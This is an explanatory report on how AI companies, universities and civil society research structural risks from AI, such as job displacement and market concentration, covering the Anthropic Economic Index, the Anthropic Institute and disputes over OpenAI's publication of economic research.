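# How AI companies, universities and civil society research structural risks from AI for policymakers

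## What structural risks are and why governments need others to research them

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) come from the way AI changes incentives, markets, institutions and the balance of power, or from the way these push people to build and use AI. They can cause harm even when every system works as its makers intended and nobody means to hurt anyone. Researchers' examples include workers being displaced, a few large companies controlling markets, privacy eroding, and crises between nuclear powers escalating because one side fears its weapons are vulnerable.

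Governments must decide how to respond to these risks, but they often lack the evidence or the specialists to study them alone. They draw on AI labs (the companies that train the most advanced models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), university researchers, and civil society, which includes think tanks, campaign groups, non-profit evaluators, unions and foundations.

### Misuse, accident and structure

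The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article that the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote for the website Lawfare. They observed that analysts had settled on two kinds of AI risk, misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person uses AI unethically, for instance to make deepfakes (realistic but synthetic photos, video or audio) for a phishing attack. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. People who worry about misuse want to keep dangerous tools away from bad actors, while people who worry about accidents want systems that engineers can understand and that do not fail badly in new conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both views useful, but thought that people who hold them tend to look only at the final cause of a harm and so miss earlier points where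 a government could step in.

The article uses railways as an example. According to one prominent account of how the First World War began, Europe's railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Decisions that leaders made under uncertainty, and largely for defence, then helped to spread the war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. The article acknowledges that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example only has to show that such a mechanism is possible.

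Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask two questions about any AI risk. One is whether AI changes the situation in which people decide, so that even competent and well-meaning people feel pressure to do something harmful or dangerous. A technology can do this by making attack and defence harder to tell apart, or by making a contest seem winner-take-all. In 2019, analysts had worked this out most clearly for nuclear deterrence. If AI helped a state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival might escalate early in a crisis, and this could lead to war even if neither side used AI weapons. Similarly, if AI brings larger returns to larger companies, monopolies may form even if no company breaks a rule.

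The other question is whether existing structures cause risks from AI, including some that at first look like accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe report them, showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. (The article appeared about a year after the crash, so it relies on early accounts.) More and better engineers might have helped, but they would still have been under pressure to sacrifice safety to make the car look good.

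To show when a structural perspective matters, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much a risk would change if one agent behaved differently. If the danger would fall sharply once a malicious user lost access or a careless engineer took more care, then misuse or accident describes the case well enough. They argue that in many situations the level of risk would barely change. Similarly, with an avalanche, it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

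On the disputed reading of 1914, the railway case passes this test easily, because even with a calmer war minister in one capital, the other powers' timetables would still have forced governments to act quickly. The Uber crash is a harder case. A single engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might well have saved a life, so on a strict reading the crash fails the test. Distinguishing the crash from the risk resolves this. One person could perhaps have prevented this crash, but the risk of a similar one would have remained as long as the unit won funding for a smooth demonstration and not for caution.

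### A perspective and a class of risks

The difficulty with the Uber case still affects the term. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, notes that people were using it for different ideas, and proposes treating "structural" primarily as a perspective. This perspective involves asking how incentives make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that end in harm. Because anyone can ask this about any risk, including accidents and misuse, some popular questions, such as what share of AI risk is structural, have no clear answer. Policymakers can instead ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

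Clarke and Whittlestone still found two groups of cases worth naming, which match the two questions from 2019. The first group is AI risks with structural causes, such as the disabled brake, or a habit of open publication that spreads models others can misuse. The second is risks that do not look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war after AI has exposed hidden launch sites. Both groups overlap with accident and misuse. In a later reply to a reader, Clarke called the whole sorting exercise mostly confusing, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of them, and that nobody can say precisely when a case is "mostly" one of these.

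Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, keeps the idea of a class and divides it into three:

- Antecedent structural causes, where a norm or incentive comes before the hazard. Kilian's example is the software world's habit of open release, which can put a powerful model into everyone's hands before anyone knows its dangers.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology comes before the social change. The example is the recommendation algorithms of social media and their supposed effect on political polarisation, which Kilian offers as something widely believed more than as something proven.
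- Deleterious feedback loops, where structure and technology drive each other. Competition leads companies to release sooner, governments then invest more for reasons of national security, and the extra investment sharpens the competition.

Kilian admits that the scheme has a chicken-and-egg problem and writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes the third category hard to distinguish from the others. The scheme is best read as advice on where to start looking. The starting point matters to policymakers because a publishing norm and a recommendation algorithm call for different remedies.

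A more basic objection is that nearly every risk from AI has structural causes, so the term doesn't distinguish some AI risks from others. Kilian attributes the view that most AI risks are inherently structural to Clarke and the AI researcher David Krueger. Clarke's post claims only that one can look at any risk structurally. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, comes closer to the stronger claim ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future). In the discussion below that post, the safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different worry, that calling a disaster structural suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that the word could give this impression but thought "accident" was worse, because it leads people to conclude that developers need only be more careful and to overlook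 the incentives that push developers towards less care.

Both objections are much weaker if "structural" has two uses. The word can describe a perspective, which needs no boundary and doesn't excuse anyone; the Uber engineers made a choice, and their employer set the terms of it. It can also describe a class of risks that a change in one actor's behaviour would do little to remove. The boundary of that class is vague, like that of poverty, but researchers can study the clear cases without settling the doubtful ones. Job losses across a whole economy are a clear case, because no single employer or lab could prevent them by acting differently.

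### Systemic risk in EU law

"Systemic risk", a similar phrase in European law, has a narrower meaning. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act and the accompanying definition, it is a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on the model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing effort.

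The two ideas overlap. *Recital 110* of the Act counts harm to democratic processes and to economic security among the possible systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act, adds concentration of power to the examples companies should consider. But it singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, one can identify a model and ask its provider to assess it.

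Regulators often cannot trace a structural risk to such a model. If thousands of firms stopped hiring trainees because cheap, ordinary models did the work, society might suffer a good deal, but the risk would probably still fall outside the legal category because it is not specific to the most capable models. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that its obligations would bind only about 5 to 15 companies.

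### Why testing a model does not reveal them

According to *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026), oversight of AI rests largely on measurement. Benchmarks score what a model can do, and red teams act as attackers to try to make it fail. These tests examine a model's outputs for given inputs, but they don't measure how the world around the model changes, which is what researchers need to know to assess structural risk. For example, a model would get the same test scores in a country with many rival suppliers as in a country with only one, even though the danger of monopoly would differ.

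Sometimes the risk depends on what people believe. Kilian notes that nuclear deterrence could weaken if a state merely suspects that its opponent can destroy its arsenal, and testing a model does not measure what a foreign military suspects. Effects can also take time to appear. In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo uses social media as the standard example, because its effect on the world was delayed until people changed their behaviour.

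In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose widening safety evaluation to cover three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They use misinformation as an example. At the first layer, testers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the second, they examine whether people believe those statements, which depends on who uses the product and how clearly it labels synthetic content. At the third, they examine whether public trust in shared media declines, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. The researchers consider capability tests "critical, but insufficient". Their survey of existing safety evaluations found that 85.6% dealt with capability, 9.1% with human interaction and 5.3% with systemic impact, according to Google DeepMind's (2023) summary.

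Those figures are three years old and may not describe current practice, but researchers still make the same complaint. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Reality Check* (2025) that conventional evaluation deals poorly with the human and societal factors that determine what happens in schools, hospitals, banks and workplaces. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) that auditors should track how problems compound along the AI supply chain as well as check the model. Studying systemic impact also takes different skills from studying capability. Finding out whether trust in the media has fallen, for example, requires surveys, comparison groups and several years of data, which is closer to social science than to software testing. Gasser and colleagues add that tests are developed under the same competitive pressures as the products,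 so these structural pressures affect the measurements too.

The labs know about this gap. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind aims to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks by extending the one-agent test of 2019 to AI systems, and Dafoe is a co-author. According to the paper, one can assess misalignment by examining the model, but assessing structural risks requires looking at the wider setting in which people use it.

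The Google DeepMind paper then sets structural risks aside as "out of scope" because the category is much bigger, each risk often needs its own approach, and a developer can do little where the remedy is a new norm or institution. What counts as a solution may itself be a political question. According to the paper, better alignment techniques should help somewhat, since a regulator could then require models to follow rules that are hard to state exactly. This scope is reasonable for a technical paper, and other Google DeepMind teams, including Weidinger's, have written about societal effects. But a government that reads only a lab's technical safety plan will learn very little about structural risk.

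### Who can do the research

Governments lack some of the data and expertise they need to research structural risks themselves. Their administrative data, the records such as tax and business registers that they keep for their own purposes, has coverage that no outsider can match, though a tax register shows a firm's payroll but not what its staff ask a chatbot to do. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest practical obstacle to dealing with structural causes was regulators' lack of resources and competence. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter said that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for the Act, had excellent staff but too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody with the job of tracking the frontier of AI development. They recommended 100 people for its safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole.

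Labs start with the most information about the technology. They hold usage data, the records of what people and firms do with their models, and they see new capabilities months before anyone else. But because they also sell the models, a lab that finds its models are displacing workers has a commercial reason to play down the finding or withhold it. Outsiders who lack the usage data cannot easily tell whether it has done so.

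The most important method university researchers bring to this subject is causal identification, which means designing a study to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other things that changed at the same time, such as interest rates. Critics with no stake in the work also check it through peer review, which takes months or years. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked for more social scientists and historians, who study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them, and said that few outside economics had paid attention to AI. But universities depend on others for data and for an understanding of what AI systems can do.

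Civil-society organisations are often closest to the people who bear the harm. Unions hear from members about changes to their work well before those changes appear in official statistics. Campaign groups can criticise a company freely because they have no access to its data to lose, though they are less free when an AI lab or its investors fund them. Kilian writes that watchdogs and journalists often lack both the access and the technical skill to audit proprietary models, especially those in military use.

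### From research to policy

A finding about structural risk has to pass through several stages before it can affect what a government does, and it can stall at any of them. Researchers first need access to evidence. A company may refuse access, privacy law may forbid it, or nobody may have collected the evidence. No records exist of dangers that have not yet occurred, so researchers use models, historical comparison or scenarios to study them.

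Analysis is a separate step because the people who have the data can't always interpret it. A lab can count how many users ask its model to write code. But to find out how this affects programmers' wages, someone must compare programmers with similar workers whom AI affects less.

The next stage is publication. The data owner or funder may have a right of publication review, which lets it see, comment on, delay or block the findings before release. Unpublished research may still guide the company that paid for it, but nobody outside the company can check it, and the public record then contains only the results the company was willing to show.

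Published work still has to reach officials who can act on it, in a form they can read and before they decide. Even a good journal article can't inform a vote if it appears a year later. Think tanks and campaign groups put much of their effort into reaching officials through briefings, testimony and replies to consultations.

The last step, use, is the hardest to establish. A citation in a government report shows that someone read at least a summary of the research, but officials sometimes cite studies to support a choice they have already made. A provision, a budget line or a decision to wait is better evidence if it can be traced to a particular finding. Even then, the effect may be small, because addressing a structural risk usually requires several actors to act together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a collective norm requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits,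 technical means of monitoring compliance, and enough political power to punish violations. Researchers can help with the definition and the monitoring, but the power to punish has to come from governments.

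## Anthropic's usage data and its in-house institute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published statistics since early 2025 on the tasks people use Claude for, in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. In March 2026 it moved the economists who produce the index into a new in-house research body, the Anthropic Institute. The index gives governments evidence that nobody outside the company could have gathered, but Anthropic holds the data, analyses them and decides what to publish.

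### How Anthropic makes the Index

Each edition starts from a sample of conversations. The first, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), used one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, and excluded business customers. Later editions added traffic from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

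Anthropic runs the sample through Clio, a tool that uses Claude to describe conversations in bulk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes its stages. A small model notes a few features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar notes and discards groups with too few conversations or users. A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence summary for each remaining group, and another model checks the summaries for personal information.

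For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations as lists of tasks. The database has nearly 20,000 task statements, so Handa's team arranged them as a tree. Claude picks a broad branch, then a narrower one within it, until it reaches a single task. For a request to find out why a web page keeps crashing, Claude might pick computing, then software maintenance, and finally "modifying software to correct errors".

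Claude also labels how the user and the model worked together, and Anthropic groups these patterns into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends back brief corrections. In augmentation, the user learns something, asks Claude to check their work, or develops a piece of work with it over several turns.

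For the first edition, the researchers counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. As the last step, Anthropic put the resulting data set online for anyone to use and invited economists and policy experts to comment. Outsiders can reanalyze the published totals, but they cannot check whether Claude sorted the conversations correctly because the conversations themselves are not available to them.

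### The 2026 editions

For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) analysed use in November 2025. The sample was one million Claude.ai interactions and one million API calls, according to iAfrica's *Anthropic Economic Index Finds AI Use Concentrated in Coding*. On Claude.ai, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% automation. Augmentation had led by 56% to 41% in January 2025, but automation had been slightly ahead in August 2025. Automation dominated API use throughout. More than 3,000 tasks appeared on Claude.ai, but ten of them made up 24% of conversations.

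To compare countries, Anthropic divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1, so it used Claude about twice as much as expected for its working-age population. Richer countries generally scored higher, and Anthropic saw no sign that poorer ones were catching up.

The March edition covered one million conversations from Claude.ai and the API between 5 and 12 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again on Claude.ai and that automation had fallen sharply in the API. The ten most common tasks now made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations. The 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Within the United States, use per head was becoming more equal, but more slowly than before. In January, Anthropic had estimated that use per head would be equal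 across states in two to five years. After one more round of data, it revised the estimate to five to nine years. A government would be unwise to base a regional programme on a trend that can shift so much in three months.

In June, Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day. Earlier editions had each relied on a seven-day sample, so the time of year could affect the results. Coursework, for example, fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Anthropic also added a classifier that identifies what each conversation produces. Outside Claude Code, the company's programming tool, 17% of conversations produced an explanation and 15% produced a document or report.

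The June edition also included the first results of a survey in which Anthropic linked about 9,700 users' answers to samples of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. One in ten thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job. That is slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the US, although Anthropic notes that people in its respondents' occupations would usually face less risk than average. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women, so the results describe regular Claude users rather than workers in general.

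Anthropic has since published research on narrower groups of users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study that the company released on 5 November, covering 207,049 sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of Claude sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought that coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. How often people use AI for a task is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

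### From usage to exposure

Economists connect AI usage with jobs by estimating exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or already does. In March 2026 Anthropic published a paper by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, that combines both kinds of estimate in a measure they call observed exposure.

A task counts towards observed exposure only if it meets two conditions. First, Eloundou and colleagues must have rated it in an earlier study as something a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, alone or with extra software. Second, it must appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. The economists give automated use full weight and augmentation half weight. They then average across the occupation's tasks, giving more weight to those that take up more working time.

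Imagine an insurance clerk whose job consists of ten tasks:

| Tasks | Share of working time | Could a language model speed them up? | Use of Claude at work | Weight | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | Yes | Automated | 1 | 30 points |
| 3 | 20% | Yes | Augmentation | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 2 | 20% | Yes | Too little to count | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 30% | No | None | 0 | 0 points |

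The clerk's observed exposure is 40%. A theoretical measure would give 70% if none of the seven feasible tasks needed extra software. If the insurer fully automated the three tasks in the second row, observed exposure would rise to 50%, but the clerk might keep the job, because the insurer could use the time saved to process more claims instead of cutting staff. If the insurer had bought a rival company's model, Claude's records would not show the change.

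Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry workers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had none. Computing and mathematical jobs as a group had an observed exposure of 33%, compared with a theoretical exposure of 94%.

Massenkoff and McCrory first compared their measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job projections up to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra exposure, projected employment growth was 0.6 points lower. The theoretical measure alone showed no such relationship. The economists took this as "some validation", though they called the relationship slight. It is weak evidence that their measure can predict job losses, because they also say that past official projections added little to what one could learn by extending existing trends.

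They then used the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If AI were putting exposed people out of work, the gap should have widened, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists roughly estimated that the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it could easily have missed a rise of less than one point.

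Unemployment was also flat among exposed workers aged 22 to 25. But these figures can miss people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report and some stop looking, so the economists also counted how many young people started new jobs. After ChatGPT's release, young people entered highly exposed occupations at a rate that was on average 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. The economists caution that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Anthropic corrected the chart of these results on 8 March because it had swapped the two groups' labels, as TechInformed reported.

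### What the data can support

The Index is good evidence of what Claude's users ask it to do and how their requests change. Using it to describe the whole economy is much riskier, because it leaves out people who use only ChatGPT or Gemini, or no AI at all. The Index also does not show who is asking. Handa and colleagues point out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning their own meals. They also could not see what users did with the answers, and a fixed list of tasks leaves out any new work that AI creates.

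Changes in Anthropic's own products can also look like changes in the economy. In the June edition, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. If writers move from chat to Claude Code, measured automation may rise even though they publish the same articles. Programming has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code splits a job into many small requests. An official who saw only the Claude.ai figures might wrongly conclude that people were using AI less for programming.

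Another problem is that Claude classifies its own transcripts, including by whether it succeeded at the task. In the March edition, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than that of newer users, after adjustment for task, model and country. Anthropic suggests that the longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but acknowledges that people who gave up on it are missing from the data.

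Anthropic checks some of these labels. Handa's team had people review a sample of the task matches, and in January the company compared its newer measures with outside benchmarks and concluded that the measures were "directionally accurate". That may be enough to tell whether a type of use is growing, but it is less reassuring when a result depends on a few percentage points. In August 2025, for example, automation led augmentation by only about two points.

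Giving outside researchers wider access to Claude usage data would make Anthropic's findings easier to check, but could put users' privacy at greater risk. In August 2026 Anthropic presented a pilot in which external researchers ran studies on the data, and it reported that an outside privacy audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues are not convinced that the audit settles the matter, because they extracted private details from invented medical chats on a local copy of Clio. Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged in *Clio* (2024) that several safeguards might fail at once.

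Even perfect usage data would contain no wages, hires or dismissals, which is why Massenkoff and McCrory needed a government survey to study employment.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic formed its Institute by combining three teams. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of Anthropic's models, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research produces the Index. Jack Clark, a company co-founder, leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. It had about 30 staff at launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

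Several of the first recruits had academic backgrounds. Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, took leave to study how very advanced AI could change economic activity. Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School who had worked at Google DeepMind, joined to lead research on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect the economists' work with model training.

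On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda, which has four areas:

- Economic diffusion covers who adopts AI, what it does to jobs and how the gains could reach more people. One question is how professions will train senior staff if AI does the work that juniors used to learn from. Another is whether AI companies and governments could adjust the speed of adoption sector by sector, much as central banks adjust interest rates.
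- Threats and resilience covers new dangers from AI and defences against them, including whether AI favours attackers over defenders and what emergency hotlines states and companies might need.
- AI systems in the wild covers effects on people and institutions, such as what happens to a population's beliefs when many people consult the same few models.
- AI-driven R&D covers how far AI is speeding up science, including the development of its own successors, and who could slow that process down.

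Many of these questions concern structural risks, which Google DeepMind's technical safety plan excluded. In the agenda, the Institute commits to publishing more detailed usage data more often and to trying to act as an "early warning signal" for major disruption.

The Institute also belongs to a company that tries to influence legislation. When Anthropic announced the launch, it said it also planned to expand its public policy team and open an office in Washington. That team works on subjects in which the company has a commercial stake, including export controls and infrastructure. Its head, Sarah Heck, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are both credited as co-authors on the first Index paper, so research and policy already overlapped before the Institute existed. At the time of the launch, Anthropic was also suing 17 federal agencies because the government had classified it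 as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic expects the Institute to influence the company's decisions. It also wants the research to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust helped write the agenda. Neither the launch announcement nor the agenda describes a right for researchers to publish findings if the company objects.

### The view from inside a lab

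Anthropic defends this arrangement by arguing that researchers need close contact with the most advanced systems to understand their effects, and that a lab sees those effects first. Its best example is its own workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company could be a "leading indicator" for the wider economy. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour of employee work. From early 2025, juniors' share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

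An outsider could hardly have collected these figures, and official statistics would take much longer to show such a change, if they showed it at all. But it is difficult to say how much of the change AI caused. Anthropic had tripled in size within a year, and a company growing that fast might want more experienced staff for other reasons. In an April survey, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This suggests that AI played a part, but most managers did not report such an effect. The researchers caution that much of what Anthropic does would not work across the economy.

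Researchers inside a lab can also act on what they learn, whereas university economists can study the same questions but cannot change how Anthropic trains Claude. McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology towards helping workers rather than replacing them. He did not know whether this was possible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

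The main reason not to rely on such research is the company's interest in the results. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) cautioned readers that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, because this attracts users and investors. Anthropic's economists have nevertheless published findings that do not fit that portrayal well. Fortune (2026) contrasted McCrory's conclusion that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labour market with Amodei's suggestion, in June, that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

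This disagreement is some evidence of independence, but not strong evidence, because almost any result would help the company with some audience. Investors may like to hear that a technology will transform the economy, while regulators may relax if no one has yet lost a job to it. Readers therefore cannot judge the research by whom it pleases, and do better to ask which parts they can check. Anyone can repeat the unemployment analysis with the public survey, but the exposure scores depend on Claude's usage records.

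A labour ministry could still use the Index to decide which occupations to investigate. If automated use of Claude rises quickly in customer service, for instance, the ministry could check its own payroll and benefits records for that occupation before deciding whether to pay for retraining. It would then benefit from the lab's speed without relying on the lab's interpretation of the data.

More outside research would also help. Anthropic has offered to pay for some of it, pledging $200 million in June 2026 for research into AI's economic impact (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026). The money could support work that the company does not control, but it would also give more economists a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

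### Reaching policymakers

Anthropic uses its research to support its policy positions. In a paper on AI and work, Anthropic cites Massenkoff and McCrory, together with a university study, for the claim that employment growth has been weaker for entry-level workers in exposed occupations. The sentence uses the word "suggests" but omits the other explanations that the two economists had listed. An official who read only the policy paper would probably be more confident in the claim than the researchers were.

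In September 2026 the company released an interactive tool that lets users test assumptions about AI and the economy. In the mildest scenario described in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), growth rises a little and workers notice few effects. In the most extreme one, the economy grows at more than seven times its current pace and nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI, with fewer than half of them finding new ones. The researchers do not say which outcome is more likely. Clark, discussing what such growth would allow governments to do, said "Policymakers should get ready to spend."

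Clark also has access to very senior officials. On 17 October he lectured at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok and urged policymakers to prepare for AI-driven science, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026). The invitation is evidence that officials want to hear from the company, but not that they have used the Index to make a decision.

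## OpenAI's economists and the dispute over publication

Like Anthropic, OpenAI employs economists and decides which of their findings to publish. In December 2025, WIRED reported that some of these economists thought the company was holding back bad news about AI and jobs. OpenAI denied it. Six months later, the company invited outside economists to study its data, on condition that they coordinate publication with OpenAI.

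### What WIRED reported

According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, four unnamed sources told WIRED that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit in frustration over what they saw as a growing reluctance to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Landymore paraphrases this as "propaganda arm", which is harsher than the wording WIRED's sources relayed.

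Shortly afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", and it should build solutions as well as publish research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, told WIRED that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team studied possible disruption as well as benefits.

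These claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Cunningham was an economist at OpenAI and now works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | METR, on its own website |
| Kwon told staff that OpenAI should take responsibility for outcomes | WIRED, which saw the message |
| Cunningham wrote that the team risked becoming an advocacy arm | People who described his message to WIRED |
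| At least two people left because of limits on publication | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI became less willing to publish unfavourable findings | Unnamed sources; OpenAI denies it |

Cunningham's job history comes from his METR staff page, *Tom Cunningham*, which gives no reason for his move. Neither eWeek nor Landymore identifies a finished study that OpenAI refused to release. This is the biggest gap in the case against the company, because outsiders could judge a particular study on its merits but can only believe or disbelieve a report of general reluctance. OpenAI's reply also has a gap, since a company can do more research every year and still be selective about which results it releases.

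Kwon's message is the best-documented evidence, and it is consistent with both accounts. On a generous reading, he was asking OpenAI to address the job losses it might cause. But if staff took him to mean that OpenAI should delay publishing worrying results until it had a remedy, findings about problems nobody knows how to solve would be delayed the longest.

The team's place in the company adds to the suspicion. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which summarizes a WIRED article, Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political adviser known for damage control. Lehane's job is to win over governments, so he has a reason to care how a paper on job losses will look, but this doesn't show that he ever interfered with one.

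### Brundage's earlier complaint

A year before WIRED's report, another researcher, Miles Brundage, complained under his own name about limits on publication. He had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then head of policy research and finally senior adviser on "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the world were for highly capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that so many people now reviewed the company's output from different angles that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him.

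Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI and said he could not easily rank them, though Gizmodo presents the limits on publishing as his reason. The other two were that he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he had come to do. He thought it reasonable for companies to restrict publication to some extent and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much." His post is good evidence that review was already burdensome in 2024, but it doesn't show whether unfavourable economic findings fared worse than other work, as WIRED's sources alleged.

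His departure also changed who supervised the economists. Until shortly before he left, they had worked under Pamela Mishkin in his AGI Readiness team. OpenAI broke up that team and moved them to Chatterji. Fortune (2024) linked Brundage's complaint to chief executive Sam Altman's earlier rebuke of Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Publication review did not apply to Toner, who co-wrote the paper as an outside academic, but employees could still draw conclusions about how management takes criticism.

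### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has published research on job losses since the dispute. In *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), its economists estimated that 18% of US jobs were at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term, and that even these were more likely to be reorganised or to grow than to be lost. Morningstar described the study as pushing back against gloomier forecasts and reported the figure as "just 18%". Roughly 160 million people are employed in the United States, so 18% would be close to 29 million jobs. The report warns against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run effect.

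In *The “How” and “Why”*, an essay on how they work, OpenAI's economists write that they aim to measure and inform without overclaiming, and that a small team inside an AI lab cannot be the only source of truth. Their subjects include layoffs and the distribution of economic power. They explain how they choose topics but not what happens when a finding is awkward for OpenAI.

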